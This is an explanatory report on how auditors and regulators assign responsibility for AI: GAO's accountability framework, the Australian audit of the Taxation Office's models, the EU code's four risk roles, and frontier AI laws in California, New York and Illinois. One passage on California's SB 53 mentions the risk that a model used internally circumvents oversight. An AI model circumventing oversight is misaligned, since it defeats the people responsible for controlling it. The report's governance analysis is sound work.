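A supreme audit institution examines government departments and agencies and usually reports to the legislature. In the United States, this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In Australia, it is the Auditor-General, supported by the National Audit Office.

Such an auditor is outside all three lines of the bodies it audits. For example, the Commissioner of Taxation heads the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). The ATO has a risk committee and an internal audit programme, and its Audit and Risk Committee gives the Commissioner independent advice and assurance. The people in these roles can all warn the Commissioner about a problem, but if the problem is the Commissioner's own arrangements, they would be reporting it to the person responsible. The Auditor-General reports to Parliament, to which the Commissioner has to answer.

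An agency also has less influence over this auditor than a company has over its certification body, which the company pays and which audits only the scope the company has set. The Australian National Audit Office chose the ATO as the first agency in a new series of audits, decided what to examine, and paid the cost of about A$893,000. The ATO could not have kept its data scientists out of the audit by narrowing the scope, but it could have rejected the recommendations.

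### Four principles and 31 practices

The best-known criteria for these audits are in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for organizations that use or build AI and for their auditors. GAO drew on published literature, interviews, and an expert forum it held in September 2020. It counted a practice as "key" only if at least two independent sources described it as important. This is a sensible way to find what experts agree on, but it does not show that the practices prevent failures.

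The 31 practices fall under four principles:

| Principle | Aim | Practices | An example that bears on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Establish processes to manage, operate and oversee AI | 9 | Define roles, responsibilities and delegated authority (1.2) |
| Data | Use reliable and representative data | 8 | Document where the data came from (2.1) |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the programme's objectives | 9 | Define procedures for human supervision (3.9) |
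| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | 5 | Record monitoring results and any corrective action (4.3) |

GAO intended the framework for a broad audience, including industry, and wanted organizations to know in advance how auditors would evaluate their systems. In an August 2021 email, GAO pointed the NIST team writing the AI Risk Management Framework to it (Mayo, 2021, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*), and NIST's Playbook now cites it.

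Several of the governance practices concern who does what. Under practice 1.1, on goals, auditors check whether an agency has specified who should achieve each goal and by when. Under 1.4, they compare people's skills with their responsibilities, and under 1.6 they consider whether the agency has defined how much risk it will tolerate from the system.

Under Practice 1.2, the main one here, an agency should define clear roles, responsibilities and delegation of authority, so that the system operates effectively, people can correct it in time, and oversight continues. This applies throughout the system's life, which GAO divides into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. Delegation matters because the person formally responsible for a system is often not the person who has to act when it fails.

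GAO attaches two questions to practice 1.2. What are the roles, responsibilities and delegated authorities of the people involved? To what extent has the agency made these clear to them? To answer, auditors follow three procedures:

1. Collect organization charts, the charters of governance boards, and policies or guidance that define roles.
2. Review them to assess whether the roles are clear, and whether the structure allows for timely corrections and oversight.
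3. Interview managers and other relevant people to find out whether staff at all levels understand the roles.

Auditors can interview many people besides managers. For the related practice on goals, GAO suggests talking to developers, data scientists, legal officers, civil liberties advocates and end users, among others.

### Testing the practice at Hospital B

Suppose Hospital B belongs to the national government, so the public auditor can examine its X-ray software. The auditor collects a chart showing that only the head of radiology can switch the software off. The chart is clear enough that an auditor who checked nothing else might be satisfied.

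She then considers whether the hospital could correct a fault in time. If the software began marking every scan as urgent on a Saturday night, someone would need to reach the head of radiology at home. She interviews the night staff. One radiographer believes the IT help desk can switch the software off, but the help desk staff believe the supplier has to do it. The auditor could report that the authority exists but that the hospital would probably not use it in time.

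This is a better test than reading the chart, but it could still miss the hospital's biggest weakness, which is that the operations manager checks his own work. Neither question under practice 1.2 covers whether the person overseeing a system is independent of the person running it. If everyone at the hospital understood that he did both jobs, the roles would be clear. The auditor could still object that checking his own work is not oversight, but she would be relying on her own view of what oversight requires.

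An example GAO takes from Singapore raises a similar problem. A company scores the risk of each proposed AI project and sends only the high-risk ones to a governance council. The council doesn't have to review low-risk projects, such as a tool that sorts meeting requests, but whoever does the scoring decides which projects it reviews. A manager who scores his own project can avoid review by rating it low-risk.

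GAO's criteria allow an auditor to ask who can stop a system. The monitoring phase includes returning to an earlier phase or, if necessary, retiring the system, and practice 1.2 covers authority during monitoring. But like NIST, GAO lets the organization decide who should have that authority.

### The European white paper and later criteria

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had already published a more technical guide, which AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates to November 24, 2020. They wrote it for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning, in which software infers rules from data. The five offices drew on scientific findings, pilot audits of AI, and their experience of auditing ordinary software projects, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and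 Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office.

The main part is an audit catalogue. According to the AI Standards Hub, it suggests audit topics based on risks and explains how to carry out tests. A spreadsheet guides the auditor through the audit.

One of the risks is overfitting, which GAO explains by citing the white paper. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data and then does badly on new cases. If developers test a model on some of the data they used to train it, its results look better than they should. This also affects accountability. Suppose the hospital's supplier tested its software partly on scans used to train it. The head of radiology may have accepted the remaining risk based on an error rate that was far too low. He would then be formally responsible for a risk he did not understand.

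The five offices were preparing for a problem they expected to grow. The UK's National Audit Office said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that, in its audit work, it was not finding many machine-learning models used for decisions.

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, notes that the white paper was revised in 2023. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* refers to the white paper and to a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit developed in 2021 and applied in 2022 to nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. The Norwegian auditors ask whether an organization has defined ownership and applies this in practice, which makes it hard for an agency to answer with an organizational chart alone. They also ask whether it assesses the algorithm's risks at fixed intervals.

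The Dutch framework is broader than the white paper in that it covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning (INTOSAI Journal, *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*). An agency therefore cannot avoid questions about who is responsible by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI.

The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit has also worked on checks for algorithms with the government's own audit service and two professional associations. These groups were eager to audit algorithms but had struggled to start. Sharing methods helps internal auditors find problems before the national auditor arrives, but it could also lead both to miss the same problems.

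The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which links national audit offices, has supported this work in some of its programmes. Between 2022 and 2025, an initiative of its development body, IDI, helped audit offices use technology and audit the technology that governments use, according to IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026). However, Outlook Business' *INTOSAI Adopts Cybersecurity, Remote Audits Work Plan for 2026-28* reports that INTOSAI's working group on IT audit will give priority to cybersecurity and remote auditing. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that one of the technical themes at INTOSAI's 25th congress was auditors' own use of AI. Auditors who use AI in their work still need a separate method for finding out who is responsible for an agency's AI.

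### The Australian Taxation Office on paper and in practice

The Australian National Audit Office applied criteria like these in its audit of the ATO. It drew on GAO's framework, the white paper, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, along with Australian laws and policies. The auditors assessed whether the ATO had effective arrangements for governing AI, for designing, developing and deploying models, and for monitoring the results.

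In May 2024 the ATO was using 43 AI models that it had built itself. Most help identify tax claims that may break the rules. None makes a fully automated decision, but 13 trigger automated actions, such as sending a message to a taxpayer or selecting a case for a compliance check.

The auditors examined the 14 models that the ATO had deployed since July 2023 and a group of models it uses for work-related expenses. They read records, met staff and followed how the systems worked. Records of AI decisions were so poor that the auditors also extracted the mailboxes of relevant officials. Few internal auditors could easily do that to their own senior managers.

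They concluded that the arrangements were "partly effective". The ATO had plenty of people and committees with AI in their remit, but several of these roles were weaker in practice than on paper:

| Person or body | Role on paper | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Review Panel | Deal with ethical issues that others escalate to it | Nobody had convened it between its creation in November 2021 and April 2024 |
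| Business Automation Governance Committee | "Fulfil" the automation and AI strategy | It had no formal role in the strategy, according to the ATO |
| Strategy Committee | Oversee how the ATO carries out the strategy | It discussed the strategy three times in two years, and regular progress reports began only in February 2024 |
| Deputy commissioner in charge of data | Be personally accountable for two major risks related to AI | The deputy commissioner received no structured, regular reports on them |

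The ATO had required ethics assessments for all its data work since January 2022, but in August 2024, 74% of its AI models in operation did not have a completed one. The ethics panel meets only when needed, and teams that do not look for ethical issues will find few to escalate to it. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that there were no serious issues.

Responsibilities were clearer within individual projects. For the 14 recent models, the ATO had defined roles and responsibilities at the design stage, but it lacked a clear arrangement for who would test, validate, review and approve a model as it moved towards use. The Australian National Audit Office also found no evidence that anyone monitored how the models performed afterwards.

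The ATO had a clearer procedure for public generative AI tools than for the models it built itself. An employee who wanted to use a public tool had to assess its benefits and risks and find a senior executive to sponsor the application. A working group reviewed the application, and a more senior group approved or rejected it. As of July 2024, the ATO had no comparable process for assessing the risk level of its own models. It also did not report to the relevant governance bodies on whether staff followed the policy on public tools.

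The ATO also lacked a complete list of its AI, which an organization needs to reliably assign responsibility for every system. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had already disclosed all its uses of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. It had since retired the original models, but in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large amounts of data.

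### Clear roles can still be badly arranged

The auditors recommended that the ATO define and communicate its structures and governance arrangements for AI, including who is accountable for each model and system. The ATO agreed to all seven of their recommendations.

This should help, but it does not settle whether the right people have the right jobs, because the ATO could follow the recommendation by documenting its existing arrangement. The deputy commissioner in charge of data leads the Smarter Data division. Its data science branch provides skills and advice on AI, and since January 2024 the division has also contained the AI governance team. The people who help build AI and the people who govern it therefore have the same boss. The deputy commissioner also owns the two AI-related risks and, in November 2024, became the official accountable for carrying out the government's policy on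 responsible AI. The ATO's risk and audit committees, which receive reports on the risks, are outside the division.

The ATO already knew about the problems. In April 2024 an internal review compared its frameworks for data, analytics, automation and AI, and concluded that the AI framework had the largest gaps. The ATO told the auditors that priorities and limited resources had slowed its work to fill gaps in data governance. It had expected to deliver an AI policy in 2024 but postponed it to December 2025. Both AI-related risks were above the level the ATO was willing to tolerate, and it expected to bring them within tolerance by the planned end of its strategy in 2029.

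Someone at the ATO had therefore done the critical analysis that effective challenge requires, but the analysis lacked the influence to produce a change quickly. An auditor who asked only whether the ATO had a review function could have missed this lack of influence, because the review itself was quite good.

The ATO made several improvements during the audit. It set up a new governance committee for data and analytics in September 2024. In December it reviewed both AI-related risks, one of which had been due for review in February, and completed an ethics assessment for the work-related expenses models. The Australian National Audit Office says it is unclear whether the ATO took these steps because of the audit. Some were probably already planned, but an overdue review is easier to postpone when no outside scrutiny is expected.

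The ATO is only one agency, and auditors chose it partly because it uses technology extensively. A less detailed result from the same audit office suggests that weak assurance is common elsewhere. In the office's audits of financial statements for 2023–24, 56 Australian public bodies reported using AI. Of these, 64% had internal policies on its use, up from 44% a year earlier, but only 27% had policies on assurance over that use.

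### Where the public auditor's view ends

The Australian audit covered how the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) governs its AI. The Australian National Audit Office says it still has to develop the capability for more technical audits of how AI tools work in practice. The auditors could establish that nobody had monitored a model, but not necessarily whether the model was wrongly selecting taxpayers for checks. The audit also excluded the ATO's wider data governance, which the audit office lists as a possible audit subject in its *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*.

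In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve European audit offices examined how well their governments had prepared for AI, from national strategies to particular projects. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) puts Estonian authorities at a fairly similar level to those of the other countries. As in Australia, the auditors looked at government bodies' use of AI.

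These bodies are mostly deployers, although the ATO also builds its own models. All 43 of those models perform specific tasks, such as estimating whether someone has left income off a tax return. The auditors could compare each model with its defined purpose and ask who was responsible for meeting it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including many its developer has not thought of, so the same question has no single answer.

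The ATO's approved tools in June 2024 included general-purpose models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The auditors could examine who at the ATO had approved these tools, but not the decisions Meta and OpenAI made about training and releasing the models, because the Australian auditor's remit is the public sector.

As a partial remedy, GAO suggests that an agency's contract to buy AI should provide enough access to the supplier's data, models and parameters (the values a model learns in training) for oversight and auditing. With that access, an auditor could test the model instead of relying on the supplier's results. The auditor would still need a separate right to see the supplier's internal records and interview its staff to find out who had approved the training run and whether anyone had tried to stop it.

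## How does the EU code of practice divide responsibility for systemic risk?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which roughly match the board and the three lines. In EU law, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must assign each responsibility, but it does not have to set up an internal audit department.

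The code therefore deals with something Australia's public auditors could not examine, which is how a developer makes decisions about its own models.

### Who wrote the code and whom it covers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the code on July 10, 2025. The EU calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". The transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* names the nine independent experts who led the drafting.

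The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for such models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier. A governance structure that suits OpenAI or Google may be excessive for a company whose model passes the threshold but is well behind the best.

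### What signing does in law

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much protection a signatory gets. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, both claim that a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has the better argument. The Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but it grants a presumption of conformity only for following harmonized standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The code's objectives fit this view, stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

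Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission also takes signatories' commitments into account in enforcement. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission announced stricter checks for companies that do not sign.

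The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic. Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign. The Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. None of these duties requires a board committee or an internal auditor, so a company that has not signed can organize itself differently.

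### The four responsibilities

The provisions on roles are in Commitment 8, which has three measures. Measure 8.1 defines the four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Closest match in the Three Lines Model | Who can hold it under the code's optional route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | Governing body | A board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
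| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | First line | Executives who also run activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the company's risk processes | Second line | At least one executive who is not responsible for those activities |
| Assurance | Giving the board, or another independent body, assurance that the processes are adequate | Third line, plus outside assurance | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit function or an equivalent |

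The code treats Measure 8.1 as fulfilled if a company follows all four entries in the last column in a way that suits the risks of its models. A company may choose another arrangement, but then it has to be ready to defend it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees is about to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Under the optional route, the head of research owns the risk because her department trained the model, and she gives narrower duties to the managers of individual projects. The chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products, assesses the risk and monitors how the research department handles it. The head of internal audit checks whether this process is adequate and reports to the board's risk committee.

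Measure 8.1 also lists five levels at which a company allocates these responsibilities, as far as they suit its structure and complexity:

1. the management body in its supervisory function, such as the non-executive directors, or another suitable independent body;
2. the management body in its executive function, meaning the senior executives;
3. relevant operational teams;
4. internal assurance providers, if available;
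5. external assurance providers, if available.

The optional route has easier requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger small mid-caps. For example, a single director can have the main responsibility for oversight, and the board can periodically assess the risk processes instead of relying on internal auditors. This makes sense for a start-up with 60 employees, but a small company can still have a dangerous model. The code partly addresses this by making the whole route depend on what is appropriate for the model's risks.

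### Where the match with the three lines is imperfect

Under the code, a developer can assign oversight to its board or to a suitable independent body, such as a council. This helps companies with unusual structures, but an independent council may not have the board's authority to dismiss the chief executive or change the budget. If the developer's council concluded that the release was reckless, it might only be able to object in writing.

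The code's second line is unusually separate from the first. NIST doesn't specify how high up the separation should go, but the code's optional route extends it to the executive level, so the chief risk officer could not report to the head of research. Both might still report to a chief executive who wants to release the model quickly.

However, the chief risk officer's job under this route includes conducting risk assessments. If the officer's team produces the assessment, somebody else has to challenge it. The head of research could, but has an interest in a favourable result, so internal audit may be the only independent check.

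The provisions on assurance are less strict about independence than one might expect. The optional route bars the chief risk officer from running research or product development, but has no similar rule for the person who gives assurance. Unlike the IIA, it also does not require the board to hire or dismiss that person. A "relevant sub-committee" can also give assurance. If that were a sub-committee of the board, directors would be giving assurance to their own colleagues, perhaps about arrangements they had helped to design.

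Commitment 8 also does not specify who can stop the work. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must determine whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The signatory must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but it can choose who applies them. It could give the chief risk officer a veto over the release or let the head of research decide whether her own model meets the criteria.

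### What "if available" means

The words "if available" make it unclear whether a signatory needs a third line. On a literal reading of the list of levels, a company without internal auditors can leave them out.

But Measure 8.1 also requires every signatory to define a responsibility for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". The words "as appropriate" qualify only external assurance. A summary of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) likewise describes assurance as one of four responsibilities that providers must define and allocate.

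The two passages are consistent if the code requires a developer to have someone provide internal assurance but lets it decide whether to set up a permanent department for this. A developer without internal auditors could, for example, give the job to a small team from its legal department. This seems the best reading. On this reading, the code requires some of the work of a third line, but not a third line as the IIA defines it.

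A company might try to exploit this by having the deputy head of research give assurance about the research department. Measure 8.1 doesn't expressly forbid this, but the code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, require signatories to read every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A deputy's report on his boss's work would do very little for that purpose, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject the arrangement.

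The phrase is odder when it applies to outsiders, because a large developer can nearly always hire an audit firm. Perhaps the drafters doubted that enough firms had the necessary skills. A company can probably justify going without external assurance about its risk processes if it can explain why its internal assurance is enough.

The code is firmer about outside tests of the models themselves. When a company reports on a model to the AI Office, it must provide any available reports from independent external evaluators. If no evaluator took part, it must justify the absence under conditions set out in the code. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

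These tests do not replace an audit of the company's governance. An evaluator might discover that the model can break into a hospital's network, but would not normally check whether the chief risk officer had warned the board.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gives criteria for grading developers' published safety policies, is clearer on this point. Its criteria include an executive risk officer, a board-level body that oversees risk, and a body that gives independent assurance, "typically an internal audit function". A developer without an internal audit function might therefore satisfy the code but lose marks from outside graders.

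### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power is the item a general management standard would be most likely to leave out. A developer's chief risk officer may need thousands of expensive chips for a week to test what a new model can do, while the research department wants the same chips to train the next one. If the head of research controls the chips, she can delay the tests without objecting to them. A signatory's management bodies have to oversee how the company allocates the chips, so they cannot treat this as a private dispute between two departments.

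Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that people with responsibilities for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The code gives seven examples of indicators, including these:

- Leaders clearly explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risk have enough independence to be unbiased.
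- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.

One indicator covers both incentives and independence, whereas each of the Federal Reserve's definitions of effective challenge named only one. It would count against the developer if the chief risk officer's team received a bonus for every model released on time. However, allowing people to challenge a decision is weaker than giving somebody the duty to do so, because when everyone is free to object to a release, each person may assume that somebody else will.

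Outsiders can check surveys and reporting channels, but the results can be hard to interpret. If a company received no reports last year, its employees may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to speak up.

The remaining two indicators are that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The code lists the ban on retaliation only as an example, but EU whistleblower law applies separately. The drafters thought existing legal protections were limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The EU has since introduced a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

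### How the text developed, and what companies objected to

The drafters published a second draft of the code on December 19, 2024 and a third on March 11, 2025. According to the European Commission, the third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final code has 10, but the drafters were simplifying its structure, so they did not necessarily drop six duties.

According to LexisNexis (2025), the third draft moved away from prescriptive rules towards results, and removed key performance indicators. The draft already required a company's safety framework to cover governance arrangements. The code kept this requirement, and a signatory's framework must now describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 fits the same approach, because it sets a general duty and offers one way to meet it, which a company can replace with another.

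The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes its changes to feedback on the previous version. The drafters later wrote that the final chapter required difficult trade-offs and had to work within legal constraints. Under the recitals, a company's effort to manage a risk should be proportionate to that risk, and smaller providers should have simpler ways to comply.

Some companies wanted further changes. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed several improvements but called parts of the draft overly complex, inflexible or beyond what the Act requires. It argued that these provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

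That objection was to the draft in general, but Commitment 8 could clash with a company's existing structure. At many research companies, the people who know most about a model's dangers work in the research department, next to the people who train it. Moving them all under a chief risk officer might make them more independent, but the company might lose some of their knowledge of how the model works. Another company might have a founder who leads research, serves as chief executive and chairs the board.

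The final text works reasonably well for the first company, which can leave its safety researchers where they are and give a separate executive a small team to monitor their work. The second company has a harder problem, because its founder would both own the risk and lead the body that oversees it. The text allows the company to use an independent council, but this helps only if the founder does not also control the council. The commitment should not be weakened to fit this company's existing structure, because the founder's dual role is a reason for having it.

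According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at the firm William Fry also objected, shortly after publication, that the final code left key questions unanswered. The drafters could at least have explained in a sentence what "if available" means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office enforces the Act, not the code, so it could fine a company for having no chief risk officer only if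 it connected that gap to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to August 24. One set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48 notes that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

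Mondaq's list of subjects does not include internal roles. This is only weak evidence that the AI Office considers them unimportant, because the Office should already have each signatory's description of who is responsible for what. Signatories provide this description in their safety frameworks, which they must give to the Office unredacted within five business days of confirming them.

The AI Office also discusses the code with signatories in a taskforce. At the taskforce's meeting on July 17, 2026, the AI Office clarified the measure on monitoring models after release and a copyright measure on web crawlers, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

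The European Commission's report of October 28, 2026 is the most direct official treatment of Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". To interpret the commitment, the report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provisions. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommended priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The code remains voluntary, but a published checklist should make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know what the Commission expected.

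The AI Office can know who is responsible without knowing what they decided. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that safety depends on choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She says providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, so the AI Office cannot see them properly. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

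Part of her criticism is too strong for signatories, which must explain and justify their criteria for acceptable risk. But she is right that a description of roles and criteria can leave out the disagreement behind a decision. The developer's framework might accurately state that the chief risk officer monitors the research department, but omit that he asked for another month of tests and the chief executive refused. The AI Office can request further information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, but it would first have to suspect a disagreement.

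## What internal roles do other frontier AI rules and frameworks call for?

Most other rules for frontier developers are less specific about internal roles than the EU code. Three American states have frontier AI laws that require a developer to publish how it governs itself, but not to say who owns a model's risks or who can stop a release. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit from 2028. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary. A framework from the non-profit SaferAI has the most complete set of roles, but it is also voluntary.

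### California: governance as the developer describes it

California's governor signed SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

The main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in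 a single incident.

The provision on roles is one item in a list of subjects the framework must cover. The developer has to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The processes are the other items on the list, which include securing unreleased models against theft and responding to safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2025).

Suppose two developers write this part of their frameworks. The first says that its head of research is in charge of carrying out the framework and updates the chief executive every quarter. The second describes an internal audit team, a board committee and a chief risk officer who reviews every release. Both have described internal governance practices, so both could satisfy the provision.

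However, the second developer has taken on more legal risk. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the second developer, unlike the first, could break the law by releasing a model without the chief risk officer's review. This requirement makes a strong structure enforceable once it is published, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to describe a weaker one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million.

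A developer can also change its structure later. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define "material modification". Replacing the chief risk officer with a committee of researchers would probably count for the second developer, but its lawyers could argue that it had only reassigned staff.

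SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to CalMatters's bill digest. This requirement is the most direct way ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework could become part of a frontier developer's legal duties. But SB 53 doesn't specify which standards count or how much of them a developer has to use. Even a developer that adopted all of ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to appoint anyone to challenge its managers.

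Another item on the list is the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A chief risk officer who can block only public releases can't stop the company from using an unreleased model to write its code. A developer that takes this item seriously therefore has to give somebody authority over internal use as well, but SB 53 lets the company decide who.

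### New York dropped a named person

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

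As originally passed, the RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. The amendment replaced the whole article with one that largely follows California's approach, in which the developer describes its governance practices.

The original wording would have given the state a specific person to question when something went wrong, though it would not have created a second line, since a company could have designated its head of research. Under the replacement, a developer might attribute a decision to "our cross-functional review process", and a regulator would have to find out who was in it before questioning anyone.

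In the amendment published by the New York State Senate, the legislature's statement of intent links safety to developers taking due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The same article has sections on disclosures by large developers and on rulemaking. The state is setting up a frontier AI office within its Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer. New York could therefore set stricter requirements for roles without passing another law, although it is not obliged to.

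### Staff who report risks

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that these employees can sue, ask a court to order the developer to stop retaliating, and recover their legal fees. If an employee makes an initial showing of retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the developer.

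Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or a director, that person does not receive it.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires much the same and also lets employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as going beyond California. The firm also says New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

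The quarterly reports give directors information that managers might prefer to keep from them. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require staff concerns to reach the board. In California, an engineer who believed a new model could break into hospital networks could report this anonymously, even if her manager had told her to wait, and the directors would eventually see her report.

A quarterly summary could still reach the directors after a model is public, because a developer can finish testing a model and release it within weeks. As with ISO's reporting process, nothing happens until an employee speaks up. The protection is also narrow, because an engineer who works on the company's billing system and discovers a dangerous capability may not be a covered employee.

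### Illinois: an annual audit from outside

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it had become law by July. The framework it requires must cover internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Like the other two states, Illinois does not require the company to name a risk owner or set up a challenge function.

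Illinois differs mainly in requiring each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such an audit.

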